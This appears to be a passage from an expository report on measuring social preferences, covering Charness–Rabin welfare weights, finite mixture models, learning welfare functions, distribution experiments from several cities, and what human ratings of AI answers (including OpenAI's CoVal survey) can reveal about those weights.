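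Precision also depends on how much money a unit is worth. One hundred units were worth a dollar at Berkeley but only about 70 cents in Barcelona, yet the pooled estimate uses the same precision per unit for both. A low precision may reflect careless choices, small stakes or disagreement between participants, and the number alone is not enough to tell these apart.

The weights also cannot be determined from choices if the relevant criteria never conflict in the options on offer. In the classic dictator game, where the total is fixed, the ranking of divisions depends only on the ratio of the weight on own payoff, 1 − λ, to the weight on the lowest payoff, λδ. A person with λ = 0.5 and δ = 0.5 has weights of 0.5 and 0.25. A person with λ = 0.4 and δ = 0.75 has weights of 0.6 and 0.3, which have the same ratio. The two would rank every division of a fixed sum identically, but could disagree if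 the total varied.

Games in which the chooser is always ahead have a similar gap, because they determine ρ but give no information about σ. A ρ of 0.4 fits a person with λ = 0.5 and δ = 0.5 as well as a person with λ = 0.4 whose social concern is only for the lowest payoff. Similarly, if every AI proposal that helps the worst-off person also raises the total, no number of ratings will reveal δ.

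Filling such a gap with an assumption about the function's shape can give a wrong answer. Heger, Slonim and colleagues (2020) tested the common practice of fixing in advance how quickly extra money loses its value to the chooser. Using simulated data, in which the true weights are known, they found that this practice can strongly bias the estimated weight on other people. A wealthy person may give more because a dollar matters less to them, but a model that gives every dollar the same value will attribute the gift to greater concern for others. The problem was especially serious in comparisons between groups that differ in how quickly extra money loses its value to them, such as rich and poor people or men and women.

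### Estimating weights for each person

The most direct remedy for pooling is to collect enough choices from each person to fit the function to them separately. Fisman, Kariv and Markovits did this in *Individual Preferences for Giving* (2007), using a graphical version of the dictator game. Participants saw a line of possible payoff pairs and could pick any point on it, rather than choosing between two preset options. The slope of the line set the price of giving, which is how much the chooser gave up for each unit the other person received.

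Experimenters can separate concern for the total from concern for equality by changing the slope. Someone who cares mostly about the total spends more on the other person when giving is cheap, while someone close to maximin spends more when giving is expensive, because keeping the two payoffs close together then costs more. In a CES function, the parameter p captures this response to price, and the weight a captures the person's overall generosity.

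Fisman and colleagues first checked whether each participant's choices were consistent with maximising any utility function, and then estimated the trade-offs. In a further experiment, they added a third person to separate a participant's willingness to give from how the participant weighed one recipient against another. In a 2005 working paper of the same title, they reported that individual preferences varied widely, from utilitarian to Rawlsian to perfectly selfish.

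Estimating each person's preferences separately takes a lot of data, and each estimate reflects that person's errors as well as their preferences. *The Many Faces of Human Sociality* (Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk, 2018) used 117 choices per participant in each of two sessions and still found that the individual estimates were widely scattered. Its simulations showed that such estimates can be strongly biased when a person's errors carry over from one choice to the next.

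### Finite mixtures: a few types of people

Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk proposed a compromise between one set of weights for everybody and a separate set for each person. In their finite mixture model, the population consists of a small number of types, each with its own weights and precision. The researcher chooses the number of types, then uses the data to estimate each type's weights, precision and share of the population, and to work out who belongs to it.

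If type k makes up a share πk of the population, and fk is the probability that a member of type k would make all the choices that a particular person made, the likelihood for that person is

π1 · f1 + π2 · f2 + … + πK · fK

Maximum likelihood then estimates the shares and all the weights together. Afterwards, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the person belongs to type k, which is πk · fk divided by the whole sum. A few choices can be enough to identify a person's type with high probability. Suppose two types are equally common, and one picks the generous option 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent. After one generous choice, the odds are 4 to 1 that the person belongs to the more generous type. After ten choices, eight of them generous, the odds are 4,096 to 1.

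The experiment took place in Zurich with university students, 174 of whom attended both sessions, three months apart. Bruhin and colleagues dropped 14 participants who repeatedly reversed their choices as the cost of changing the other player's payoff rose, and whose choices no set of weights could describe. Each session had 39 dictator games and 78 games in which the other player had first acted kindly or unkindly. The utility function was Charness and Rabin's two-person function with an added weight for kindness.

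A pooled fit to the first session gave ρ = 0.261 and σ = 0.083, or λ = 0.28 and δ = 0.68. A person with these weights would never pay to reduce another player's payoff, but up to 20 percent of participants did so at some prices. In the pooled model, these choices could only count as error.

Three types described the participants better. The values of λ and δ in this table follow from how much each type would pay, on average, to give the other player one more dollar.

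| Type | Approximate share | Would pay when ahead | Would pay when behind | λ | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly altruistic | 40% | 86 cents | 19 cents | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Moderately altruistic | 50% | 15 cents | 7 cents | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| Averse to being behind | 10% | Not significantly above zero | Pays to reduce the other's payoff | None | None |

Bruhin and colleagues estimated that the last type would pay 78 cents to reduce a richer player's payoff by a dollar. That figure is probably too high, because in their utility function it implies a weight of about −3.5, while their games could detect weights only down to −3. Either way, σ is negative, so no permitted λ and δ can describe these people. The pooled fit treated these same people's choices as mistakes.

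These weights may explain the even split over sacrificing 25 units, though the Zurich students need not resemble those in Barcelona and Berkeley. A player with a σ above 1/15, or 0.067, would prefer the option that gives the other player 750. Strong altruists, with a σ of 0.16, would clearly choose it, and people who mind being behind would clearly refuse. Moderate altruists, with a σ of 0.065, would be almost indifferent. A prediction near 50 percent can therefore match the overall split but be wrong about most individuals.

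There is no standard test for the right number of types. Bruhin and colleagues looked for the number that assigned people to types with the least ambiguity relative to the improvement in fit, then checked whether the types were stable over the three months. With two types, the model missed the minority who minded being behind, and with four, it split the moderate altruists into groups that did not persist. With three, almost everyone belonged to one type with a probability close to 1, and 76 percent of participants fell into the same type both times.

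The three types also predicted what participants did in other games, such as whether they repaid another player's trust. They predicted almost as well as individual estimates, using 12 preference weights in total instead of 640. However, the model predicted that people averse to being behind would never repay trust, and they did so when it was not too costly.

The share of people classified as selfish can depend on whether the researcher estimates the types from the data or defines them beforehand. Bruhin and colleagues found no purely selfish type, and their simulations indicated that the method would have detected one. Their review reports that Fisman and colleagues sorted participants into four predefined groups and placed about 49 percent in one whose members put their own payoff first and consider the other person's only to break ties. Many moderate altruists would look selfish in an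 experiment that never let them help by giving up only a little money.

### Learning an official's welfare function

The methods so far recover how people weigh their own payoff against others'. A designer may care more about how a trusted decision maker weighs other people against one another. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) studies how to recover the rule behind such judgements from past decisions. One of its examples is a public health official who opened and closed schools and restaurants during the Covid-19 pandemic. Each decision benefited some groups at the expense of others, so the record gives evidence of the official's priorities.

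They assumed that the official follows a weighted power mean:

M = (w1 · u1^p + … + wd · ud^p)^(1/p)

Here u1 to ud are the payoffs of d people, and the weights w1 to wd, which sum to 1, set how much each person counts. With equal weights, this is the power mean from the previous section, in which a lower p gives more priority to the worse off. At p = 0 the formula becomes a product of payoffs, which economists call Nash welfare. The learner knows everyone's payoffs under each decision and must find p and possibly the weights. The official either scores each decision or says which of two decisions is better.

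Pardeshi and colleagues proved limits on how many examples a learner needs to predict nearly as well as the best power mean. If the weights are known and the official gives scores, the number of examples does not grow with the number of people, d. If the official makes comparisons instead, it grows in proportion to log d. If the learner must also find the weights, it grows in proportion to d · log d for both kinds of data. Going from 18 people to 180 would then require about 18 times as many examples, compared with less than twice as many for known weights and comparisons. These growth rates do not give the number of examples a particular application would need.

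If each comparison has a probability e of being recorded the wrong way round, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e)². An error rate of 10 percent multiplies the number by about 1.6, and a rate of 40 percent multiplies it by 25.

A second error model is like the logit model but uses the logarithm of welfare. With a precision of 1, an official is twice as likely to choose a decision that gives twice the welfare of the alternative. The probability depends only on the ratio of the two welfare values, so doubling everyone's payoffs doesn't change it. In Charness and Rabin's model, by contrast, doubling all payoffs makes choices more predictable.

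Pardeshi and colleagues tested a practical method on data from a US nonprofit that delivers donated food. An earlier project had estimated how 18 people, including donors, volunteers and recipients, valued each possible destination for a donation, based on features such as travel time and local poverty. The researchers simulated the official's judgments by picking a value of p and a set of weights and generating noisy scores or comparisons from them. They then checked whether their algorithm could recover both. The algorithm tried many values of p and found the best weights for each.

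With scores, the recovered p approached the true value as the data became cleaner and more plentiful. With comparisons and a true p of −1.62, the recovered values varied more. Pardeshi and colleagues suggest that changes in p affect the fit less when p is negative, and the results were steadier when they repeated the test with p = 1.62. The Ann and Ben example from the previous section has the same difficulty. An equally weighted power mean prefers 60 for Ann and 50 for Ben to 40 and 80 whenever p is below about −0.6. An official who makes that choice could have a p of −1 or of −50, so comparisons can show that someone gives priority to the worst off without showing how strong that priority is.

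The method also inherits any errors in the payoffs, which Pardeshi and colleagues took as given but which someone must estimate in practice. It searches only among power means, which exclude the Charness–Rabin criterion W except at its two extremes. For example, an official who follows W with δ = 0.5 in a group of three prefers 400 each to payoffs of 100, 600 and 700, and also prefers 100, 200 and 710 to 100, 400 and 500. An equally weighted power mean reproduces the first choice only if p is below about 0.4 and the second only if p is above about 0.93. No single p fits both, so the learner would have to treat one of the choices as an error even though they are consistent with each other.

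## Which criteria people follow when they divide money

A fitting procedure returns values for λ and δ even if people follow a quite different rule. To find out which rules people follow, experimenters offer them choices for which the rival functions predict different decisions.

### The Barcelona and Berkeley games

Charness and Rabin ran 29 different games with 467 participants, who made 1,697 decisions. Most of the 319 participants in Barcelona studied economics or business, while the 148 at Berkeley came from a wider range of subjects. There were seven two-person dictator games, 20 two-person games in which the other player could move first, and five three-person games, counting games played in both cities twice. When both players had a decision to make, everyone played both roles, with a different partner each time. Participants were paid for one or two outcomes chosen at random.

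Charness and Rabin first counted how many choices each model could fit with some permitted pair of weights on the other player's payoff, one for when the chooser is ahead and one for when the chooser is behind. In their social-welfare model, neither weight is negative, and the weight when ahead is at least as large as the weight when behind. In the inequality-aversion model, the weight is positive when ahead and negative when behind. In the competitive model, where people want to outdo the other player, both weights are negative. All three include pure self-interest as a limiting case. The table shows the results for the two-person dictator games.

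| Model | Consistent choices, out of 232 | Choices where the model allows only one option | Correct predictions among these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | 158 (68%) | 206 | 132 (64%) |
| Competitive | 140 (60%) | 196 | 104 (53%) |
| Inequality aversion | 175 (75%) | 106 | 49 (46%) |
| Social welfare | 224 (97%) | 62 | 54 (87%) |

The 97 percent overstates how well the social-welfare model fits people's choices. In 170 of the 232 decisions, the model's permitted weights could favour either option, so neither choice could have counted against it. Either choice was also consistent with inequality aversion in 126 decisions, and with self-interest in only 26. The last two columns exclude these decisions, and the social-welfare model still does best.

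However, its 62 remaining decisions come from just two games. In one, 36 dictators could take 200 for themselves and 800 for the other player, or leave both with nothing. All 36 took the money, as self-interest also predicts. In the other, 26 dictators received 400 either way and chose whether the other player got 400 or 750. Eighteen chose 750. The 106 decisions that test inequality aversion consist of these 26 and another 80 in which raising the other player's payoff to 750 cost the dictator 25 units. The 87 percent and the 46 percent therefore describe different sets of choices. The two models make opposite predictions only for the 26 dictators who could give at no cost, of whom 18 chose as the social-welfare model predicts and 8 did not. If both options were equally popular in the wider population, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 8 percent of the time.

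The other two-person games provide firmer evidence. Second movers and dictators took 35 percent of their 266 opportunities to make a sacrifice that fits the social-welfare model but not inequality aversion. They took only 8 percent of their 120 opportunities to make one that fits inequality aversion alone. Charness and Rabin warned that the second kind of sacrifice cost more on average in their games, but they cite a separate experiment by Charness and Brit Grosskopf in which both kinds cost the same. Of 108 people, 67 percent gave up 25 pesetas to raise the other person's payoff from 625 to 1,200, but only 12 percent gave up the same amount to lower it from 1,200 to 600.

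### Three-person divisions in Berlin

Concern for the worst-off person and concern for the total both count as social welfare in these comparisons. Engelmann and Strobel's *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments* (2004) used games with three people and three options to separate these two concerns from each other and from inequality aversion. The participants were 586 students in introductory economics lectures at Humboldt University in Berlin. Most chose a division as if they were the second person in a group, and only later learned which role they had drawn.

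The table shows six of the games. For each option, it lists the payoffs of the first person, the chooser and the third person in German marks (worth about half a dollar each) and the share of participants who chose that option. Option A always has the highest total payoff. The last three columns show which option each of the other criteria selects.

| Game | Option A | Option B | Option C | Maximin | Fehr–Schmidt | Bolton–Ockenfels |
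|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax, criteria agree | 17, 10, 9 (87%) | 18, 10, 5 (7%) | 19, 10, 1 (7%) | A | A | C |
| Tax, criteria conflict | 21, 12, 3 (40%) | 17, 12, 4 (17%) | 13, 12, 5 (43%) | C | C | A |
| Modified tax | 21, 9, 3 (40%) | 17, 9, 4 (23%) | 13, 9, 5 (37%) | C | C | C |
| Envy | 16, 8, 5 (70%) | 13, 8, 3 (27%) | 10, 8, 1 (3%) | A | C | B |
| Rich chooser | 11, 12, 2 (27%) | 8, 12, 3 (20%) | 5, 12, 4 (53%) | C | A | A |
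| Poor chooser | 14, 4, 5 (60%) | 11, 4, 6 (7%) | 8, 4, 7 (33%) | No preference | C | C |

The tax games resemble a middle-income person's choice between tax systems. When redistribution to the poor also raised the total, 87 percent wanted the most redistribution, compared with 43 percent when it lowered the total. Maximin and the Fehr–Schmidt function rank the most redistribution highest in both games, so neither can explain the difference unless some concern for the total is added.

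In the envy game, option C takes 6 marks from the rich person and 4 from the poor one without giving them to anyone. The Fehr–Schmidt function ranks this option first because it brings the rich person's payoff closer to the chooser's, but only one participant in 30 chose it. Engelmann and Strobel also ran a version in which the chooser received 7 marks under option A and 9 under option C. In that version, 77 percent still chose A, giving up more than a fifth of what they could have had.

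Maximin predicts choices better than both theories of inequality aversion when the chooser is rich. But it makes no prediction when the chooser is poor, because the lowest payoff is the chooser's own 4 marks in every option. Poor choosers could favor either a higher total or more equality, and 60 percent chose the higher total. With only 30 participants, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 42 to 75 percent.

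In the two tax games where the criteria conflict, each extra mark for the poorest person lowers the total by 3, so the Charness–Rabin function ranks C first if δ is above 0.75 and A first if it is below. Because the trade-off is the same at every step, B is never the single best option, yet about a fifth of participants picked it. Some participants in an earlier version said they wanted a compromise between efficiency and fairness, a preference that a linear function cannot represent.

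Engelmann and Strobel pooled all the choices in a logit regression. An extra mark for the worst-off person multiplied the odds of choosing an option by 1.49, and an extra mark in the total multiplied them by 1.23. When the regression included both the lowest payoff and the total, the two parts of the Fehr–Schmidt formula added no significant explanatory power. When Engelmann and Strobel removed the lowest payoff, their measure of Fehr–Schmidt inequality became highly significant, which suggests that it was a proxy for maximin. The coefficients for the lowest payoff and the total correspond to a δ of about 0.66 or 0.79, depending on which other variables the regression includes.

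### Economics students and other people

First-year economics students may not be representative of other people, because they chose a subject that treats efficiency as desirable and they hear about its merits from the first semester. Fehr, Naef and Schmidt repeated the modified tax game and the poor-chooser game with several groups in Munich and Zurich in *The Role of Equality and Efficiency in Social Preferences* (2005). Option A again has the highest total payoff, and option C has the smallest gaps between payoffs.

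| Group | Modified tax: A | Modified tax: C | Poor chooser: A | Poor chooser: C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics and business students, Berlin (original) | 40% | 37% | 60% | 33% |
| Economics and business students, Munich | 66% | 23% | 58% | 28% |
| Economics and business students, Zurich | 53% | 31% | 53% | 31% |
| Other students, Munich | 27% | 58% | 25% | 54% |
| Other students, Zurich | – | – | 22% | 56% |
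| Law and medical students and bank employees, Zurich | 38% | 48% | 33% | 52% |

In their new data, economics students were about 25 percentage points less likely than other people to choose the egalitarian option, and women were about 10 points more likely than men. There was no detectable difference between people who placed themselves on the political right and those on the left. An earlier version of the paper, Fehr and Schmidt's *The Role of Equality, Efficiency, and Rawlsian Motives in Social Preferences*, reported that senior citizens and academics from various disciplines also valued equality more than efficiency.

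Fehr and colleagues also objected to the regression. The total, the chooser's own payoff and the two Fehr–Schmidt terms are linearly dependent, so the regression has to leave out at least one of them. Engelmann and Strobel left out own payoff in one version and merged the two Fehr–Schmidt terms in another. The total is no longer significant if the term for being ahead is left out instead. The raw choices in the table do not depend on these decisions and are more informative.

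The dispute appeared in the American Economic Review as a comment by Fehr, Naef and Schmidt (2006) and a reply by Engelmann and Strobel (2006), both under the title of the original article. In their 2007 survey, Engelmann and Strobel answered that the Berkeley sessions had not relied on economics students and that their results still supported the social-welfare model. In one game that allows a direct comparison, 48 percent of dictators made the 25-unit sacrifice in Barcelona, where most participants studied economics or business, and 50 percent did at Berkeley.

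Both findings can be true, because the cost of helping the other player differed greatly. Each unit the Berkeley dictators gave up brought the other player 14. In the games that Fehr and colleagues repeated, each mark for the poorer person cost the richer one 3 or 4 marks. People outside economics may well value the total, but not enough to choose it over equality at that price.

Gerlach (2017), in *The games economists play*, notes that studies have also found economics students to be more selfish than others in a range of decisions about money. Selfishness cannot explain the results here, since the chooser's own payoff was the same in every option. Gender may explain part of the difference. Engelmann and Strobel describe a study by Kamas and Preston (2006) that found a similar effect of field of study, but most of its economics students were men. Among the women, 38 percent were consistently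 inequality averse, compared with 10 percent of the men. But Fehr and colleagues still found a large difference between economists and others after controlling for gender.

Only one of the two repeated games is a problem for the Charness–Rabin function. In the modified tax game, a large share of egalitarian choices implies that many people outside economics have a δ above 0.75. In the other game, where the chooser is poor, the function ranks option A first for every δ below 1 (as long as λ is above 0), but only about 30 percent of the non-economists chose it.

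The people who chose C may not have disliked inequality as such. Someone who disregarded their own fixed 4 marks and applied maximin to the other two people would also choose C. So would someone who cared about everybody but gave enough extra weight to lower payoffs. Engelmann and Strobel calculate that the middle person would need at least three times the weight of the richest. An equally weighted power mean ranks C first only when p is below about −2, which gives strong priority to people with less.

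The Charness–Rabin function neglects everyone between the poorest and the richest person, which is a theoretical weakness and also makes it a poor description of how people divide money in larger groups. In four-person dictator games by Cox and Sadiraj (2006), the division that maximises the function left the second-poorest person with much less money, and only a small minority chose it. Bolton and Ockenfels (2006) had similar results with six people.

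### How the other person has behaved

The players in the dictator games have no history with each other. When Charness and Rabin added some, people became much less willing to sacrifice. In Barcelona, 48 percent gave up 25 units to benefit the other player in the dictator game, but only 7 percent did so when that player had first turned down a division of 550 each. At Berkeley, the share fell from 50 to 18 percent. The final choice and its payoffs were the same with and without the history.

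Charness and Rabin use the term "concern withdrawal" for people's tendency to stop making sacrifices for someone who has refused to be fair. People seldom give up their own money to punish that person. Nobody in the dictator game destroyed a division of 800 and 200, and only 6 of 58 people did so after the other player had rejected an equal split. Kindness from the other player did little to make people more generous. When the other player had given up between 725 and 800 units to offer the choice, 38 or 39 percent made the 25-unit sacrifice, fewer than when the other player had made no move. Charness and Rabin suspect that people feel less responsible for an outcome when somebody else has contributed to it.

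A small three-person game shows that reciprocity can override the social criterion W, whatever the value of δ. The first mover had turned down an option that gave all three people 800. The chooser, who received 400 either way, could then give the first mover 100 and the third person 1,200, or give the first mover 1,200 and the third person 200. The second option has both the higher minimum and the higher total, so it scores higher on W for every δ, but 12 of the 15 choosers took the first option.

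Charness and Rabin extended the function in their appendix to cover such cases. Every other person receives a demerit score between 0 and 1, which rises as that person behaves less fairly. The extended function adds a multiple of the score to the person's payoff before taking the minimum, so an undeserving person is less likely to count as the worst off. If the multiple is 400, a person with a payoff of 100 and a demerit score of 0.5 counts as having 300 in that comparison, and an innocent person with 200 takes priority. The function also reduces an undeserving person's weight in the total, and a further term can make the chooser want to harm them.

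The scores depend on what each player did and what a fair player would have done, so the extended model has to define fair behaviour for every game. Charness and Rabin thought this model too complicated to fit to data. An AI system designed to respect reciprocity would face the same difficulty outside the laboratory, because it would first have to judge who had behaved badly. A system that maximises W alone proposes the same division regardless of how the people involved have treated each other.

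### Earned money and other background facts

People also care where the money came from. Engelmann and Strobel report that in the classic dictator game, where the experimenter provides the money, dictators give away about 20 percent on average. About a third give nothing, and about a fifth split the sum equally. Todd Cherry, Peter Frykblom and Jason Shogren (2002) made dictators earn the money in a quiz. The dictators' scores determined whether they had 10 or 40 dollars to divide, and a double-blind procedure prevented the experimenters from learning who had given what. 92 percent of those with 10 dollars and 97 percent of those with 40 gave nothing, and nobody gave more than a fifth of the money.

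Anonymity explains some of the drop in giving, since double-blind procedures alone reduce it by about half. The rest suggests that people feel entitled to money they have worked for, and perhaps that they think the recipient has no claim to it. The Charness–Rabin function includes neither consideration. It treats 40 dollars earned in a quiz the same as 40 dollars given by an experimenter, so it could fit both sets of choices only with a different λ for each.

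However, whether people earned the money does not always affect how they divide it. In an experiment by Rutström and Williams (2000), participants each chose how to distribute the combined earnings of 12 people, and all but one made the most selfish choice available. When the experimenters instead gave 40 dollars to half of a group of 38 and nothing to the rest, 33 of the 38 also made the most selfish choice.

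The available options can also change how people behave. Nicholas Bardsley (2008) compared a dictator game with a version in which the dictator could only take money from the recipient. Each player started with the same amount in both versions. Someone who gives money in the first version should take none in the second, because giving shows that they think the recipient has too little already. Yet significantly more people gave in the first than refrained from taking in the second. Once taking was possible, many participants seem to have regarded leaving the starting division unchanged as generous.

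What people know about the recipients also affects how much they give. Pablo Brañas-Garza (2006) asked people to divide a hypothetical 15 euros with three recipients. They gave less than 10 percent when they knew nothing about the recipients, 62 percent when they knew the recipients were poor, and 82 percent when the donation would also arrive as medicine. A group who made the medicine decision with real money gave 86 percent. The figure for no information excludes the 28 percent of participants who gave away 10 or 15 euros in that case, which exaggerates the contrast, but the effect is still large and significant when they are included. Maximin can account for generosity towards poor recipients if payoffs include what people own outside the experiment. A designer who applies W therefore has to decide whether the worst-off person is the one who gets least from a decision or the one who has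 least after it.

### Stakeholders, spectators and the veil of ignorance

The experiments so far differ in how much the chooser stands to gain. In Barcelona, 52 percent of stakeholders kept the equal division rather than sacrifice 25 units. They may have been selfish, competitive or averse to inequality. But when Charness and Rabin gave spectators the same choice, 46 percent also preferred the equal division, which none of those three motives can explain. Charness and Rabin infer that many of the stakeholders were also protecting the lowest payoff for its own sake and not because it was theirs.

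A stake may still make a difference despite the similar percentages, since the sacrifice was only 25 units and the two groups may have different motives. When giving is expensive, stakeholders behave very differently from spectators. Engelmann and Strobel discuss an experiment by Stahl and Haruvy (2006) in which one person, the dictator, divided money between themselves and the rest of a group. When dictators had 20 dollars to divide and knew beforehand that they would decide, 83 percent kept at least three quarters. In another treatment, the sums were 20, 40 or 80 dollars, everybody chose before the experimenters picked the dictator, and the experimenters paid out only one of 15 games. Typical choices were close to an equal split. Under those conditions, a generous choice costs little on average, and people who may end up as recipients may find it easier to imagine being one.

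The Berlin students also chose before they knew their roles, which could have increased their concern for the total or for the poorest person. Engelmann and Strobel checked this by repeating two games with roles assigned in advance. The number of people who chose the highest total fell by a sixth in each game, which could easily be due to chance. Uncertainty about roles probably matters less when the chooser's payoff is the same in every option.

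A stronger form of this uncertainty is the veil of ignorance, which John Rawls used to argue for principles of justice. People choose a rule for the whole group without knowing which position they will occupy under it. Rawls believed that they would choose to protect the worst-off position. Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer tested this with groups who had to agree on a rule for distributing income. Charness and Rabin summarise the result as agreements that tend to maximise the total while guaranteeing everybody a minimum income, so the groups did not favour pure maximin. Frohlich and Oppenheimer also found that choices were related to party politics, in contrast to the results from Zurich.

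A rule with a floor resembles the Charness–Rabin function because both combine concern for the lowest payoff with concern for the total. But the rule gives the floor absolute priority until everybody reaches it, and then gives the lowest payoff no special weight, so the two can lead to different choices. Suppose the floor is 300. The rule selects payoffs of 300 and 310 over 250 and 1,250, because 250 is below the floor. It also selects 300 and 800 over 500 and 590, because both pairs meet the floor and the first has the higher total. The Charness–Rabin function requires a δ above 0.94 to make the first choice and a δ below 0.05 to make the second, so no single δ can reproduce both.

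Choices behind a veil of ignorance are also hard to interpret as concern for others. A selfish person with an equal chance of every position would want a high average, because that is their own expected payoff, and a selfish person who disliked risk would want a guaranteed minimum as insurance. A spectator's choices avoid this problem because the spectator will not occupy any of the positions.

### How common each type is

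In all these experiments, some people are selfish, while others try to raise the lowest payoff (maximin), raise the total or reduce inequality. Estimates of how many people fall into each group vary widely. For choices with no self-interest at stake, Charness and Rabin roughly estimated that 70 percent fit social welfare preferences, 20 percent inequality aversion and 10 percent competitiveness, though these are shares of choices, not of people.

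Andreoni and Miller gave each person between 8 and 11 dictator games with different prices of giving. Engelmann and Strobel report that, among participants in that study with consistent preferences, 47 percent were closest to selfish, 30 percent to equalising payoffs and 22 percent to maximising the total. Kamas and Preston used ten three-person games like those from Berlin and found that 14 percent were selfish, 27 percent were inequality averse and 25 percent were in line with the Charness–Rabin function. The remaining third did not consistently fit any of these types. Kamas and Preston may have found less selfishness partly because they used different games and defined the types differently. Bruhin and colleagues found no purely selfish type among their Zurich students.

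In their 2025 review of the laboratory evidence and the distribution of preferences in the broader population, Fehr and Charness conclude that a large majority of people have social preferences of some kind, rather than being purely self-interested. That conclusion is consistent with all of these studies, but it is not evidence for any particular function, since inequality aversion and concern for the total both count as social preferences. Fehr and Charness also treat merit, luck and equality of opportunity as influences on how people want to distribute money.

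Most of Bruhin and colleagues' participants kept the same type over three months, but the strength of a person's motives is less stable, even within a single session. About three quarters of the people Kamas and Preston classified as inequality averse minded being behind more than being ahead in some games and less in others. No single pair of Fehr–Schmidt weights can fit both patterns. Engelmann and Strobel (2005) found even less consistency in an internet experiment with three- and five-person games.

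A recent experience can also shift people's choices. Fehr and colleagues had economics students play an ultimatum game before the two Berlin games. The share who then chose the highest total fell by 25 percentage points in the modified tax game and by 15 points in the poor-chooser game. The researchers suggest that bargaining had led the students to see one another as opponents, but wanted other experiments to confirm this. If they are right, an estimate of δ depends on both who people are and what they were doing just before they answered.

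## What people express when they judge AI systems

Most participants in the money experiments had something to gain or lose from their decisions. People who are paid to rate AI answers usually don't, because they earn the same whichever answer they prefer. Their ratings can therefore reveal at most δ, the weight on the lowest payoff relative to the total, but not λ, the weight on the social criterion relative to one's own payoff.

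### Why paid ratings cannot reveal λ

Suppose a rater compares two answers, A and B, that affect other people, and earns x for the comparison either way. In the Charness–Rabin function, the term (1 − λ) · x is the same for both answers, so it cancels:

V(A) − V(B) = λ · [W(A) − W(B)]

For any λ above 0, the rater prefers the answer with the higher W, which depends on δ but not on λ. A larger λ increases the utility difference between the answers, but a lower precision can offset this exactly. If an assistant proposed the Berkeley divisions for three strangers, W at δ = 0.5 would be 100 units higher for the even division. A rater with λ = 0.2 and a precision of 0.05 would prefer the even division 73 percent of the time, and so would a rater with λ = 0.8 and a precision of 0.0125, so no number of further ratings could distinguish the two raters.

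A rater with λ = 0 has no preference and would answer at random. Researchers could not recognise even this extreme case, because someone who cares a great deal but answers carelessly would do the same.

When the rater is also the user, the model must include the rater's own payoff again. Suppose a user asks an assistant how to settle a dispute with a neighbour over money. One answer would leave the user with 600 units and the neighbour with 200, and the other would leave each with 500. The equal settlement costs the user 100 units, but it raises the lowest payoff by 300 and the total by 200. The user prefers it if λ is above 1/(3 + δ), which is 1/3 at δ = 0 and 1/4 at δ = 1. A series of similar choices with different payoffs could determine both weights.

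If a paid rater judges the same two answers for the user, a developer could replace the rater's payoff with the user's and estimate λ as before. The estimate would then describe how the rater weighs the neighbour's payoff against the user's, rather than against the rater's own. This may be the estimate a developer wants for an assistant that acts on a user's behalf, but it depends heavily on what the developer told the rater to do.

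### What a rating may express

The rater in this example might choose an answer because they like its tone, because it does the most for the user (the answer that leaves the user with 600), or because they consider it best for everybody (probably the equal settlement). They might also follow the developer's instructions regardless of their own view. If those instructions are to reward helpfulness to the user, even a rater with a λ of 1 would choose the 600, and a model fitted to the ratings would reproduce the instructions rather than anyone's social preferences.

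The preference label is the same in all these cases. The basis for a rating also matters when developers add up several people's ratings, because a rating based on what is best for everybody already includes concern for other people.

People seldom give values as their reason for preferring an answer. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026), a study of cultural values, users explained in their own words why they preferred one response to another, and a language model sorted the explanations by the reasons they mentioned, such as helpfulness, factuality, fluency or values. Only 11.4 percent cited agreement with the user's values, and this share did not rise steadily as the values expressed in the two responses diverged. People may leave out their real reasons, so values could matter more often than this. Still, developers would usually be wrong to treat a preference as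 a judgement about values.

### Personal and world rankings in OpenAI's survey

Researchers can try to separate these motives by asking about each one. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 English readers in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Participants judged possible chatbot answers to questions where the right answer may depend on a person's values, such as whether people should stop eating beef. The dataset, called CoVal, is now public.

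For each question, participants saw four answers written by language models, most of them meant to represent different opinions. They marked any answer they found unacceptable, then ranked all four twice, first by their own values and preferences and then by what would be best for the world, explaining each ranking in writing. The public dataset contains 18,384 pairs of rankings by 1,012 people on 1,078 questions. Participants' pay did not depend on which answers they preferred, and in 41 percent of cases they said they were not at all likely to ask a chatbot such a question, so they often had no personal stake in the answer.

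Neither of OpenAI's two reports on the survey quantifies how much the personal and world rankings differ. OpenAI compared participants' preferences with rankings by a model applying the Model Spec, the company's written rules for how its models should behave, and found about 80 percent agreement. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) analysed the criteria that participants wrote and rated for each question, not the rankings.

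The first question in the public file, about beef, shows how people's personal rankings might be compared with their rankings for the world. Of the 14 people who ranked its answers, eight gave the same ranking for both, four changed only which answers were tied, and two reversed at least one pair. One of those two had a personal favorite, an answer about beef's place in different cultures, but ranked it last for the world and preferred a neutral list of considerations there.

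Fourteen people's views on one question are weak evidence about the whole dataset. Everyone justified a personal ranking just before starting the one for the world, and this fixed order may also have made the two rankings more alike. One of the 14 gave the same reason, word for word, for both.

The marks for unacceptable answers add information that a ranking leaves out. Two people may both rank an answer last, even though one finds it dull and the other finds it dangerous. For this reason, *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026), a study of which options a society should permit, assumes that each person reports both a preference over the options and which ones they would accept.

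### Why "best for the world" does not reveal a welfare criterion

When people rank answers by what is best for the world, their rankings depend on what they expect each answer to do, as well as on how they weigh those effects in W. Suppose someone ranks answer A above answer B because they think A would raise the lowest payoff by 10 units and lower the total by 30. This ranking implies a δ above 0.75. If they think the total would fall by only 10, the same ranking implies a δ above 0.5. If they think A would raise both, it is consistent with every δ. Two people with the same δ can also give opposite rankings because they disagree about what the answers would do.

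It is also unclear whom a rater means by "the world". What a chatbot tells someone about beef will probably never affect the worst-off person alive. If the lowest payoff is the same under all four answers, W ranks the answers by total payoff for every δ below 1. A rater with a δ of 0.9 would then give the same ranking as one who cares only about the total, provided they expect the same effects.

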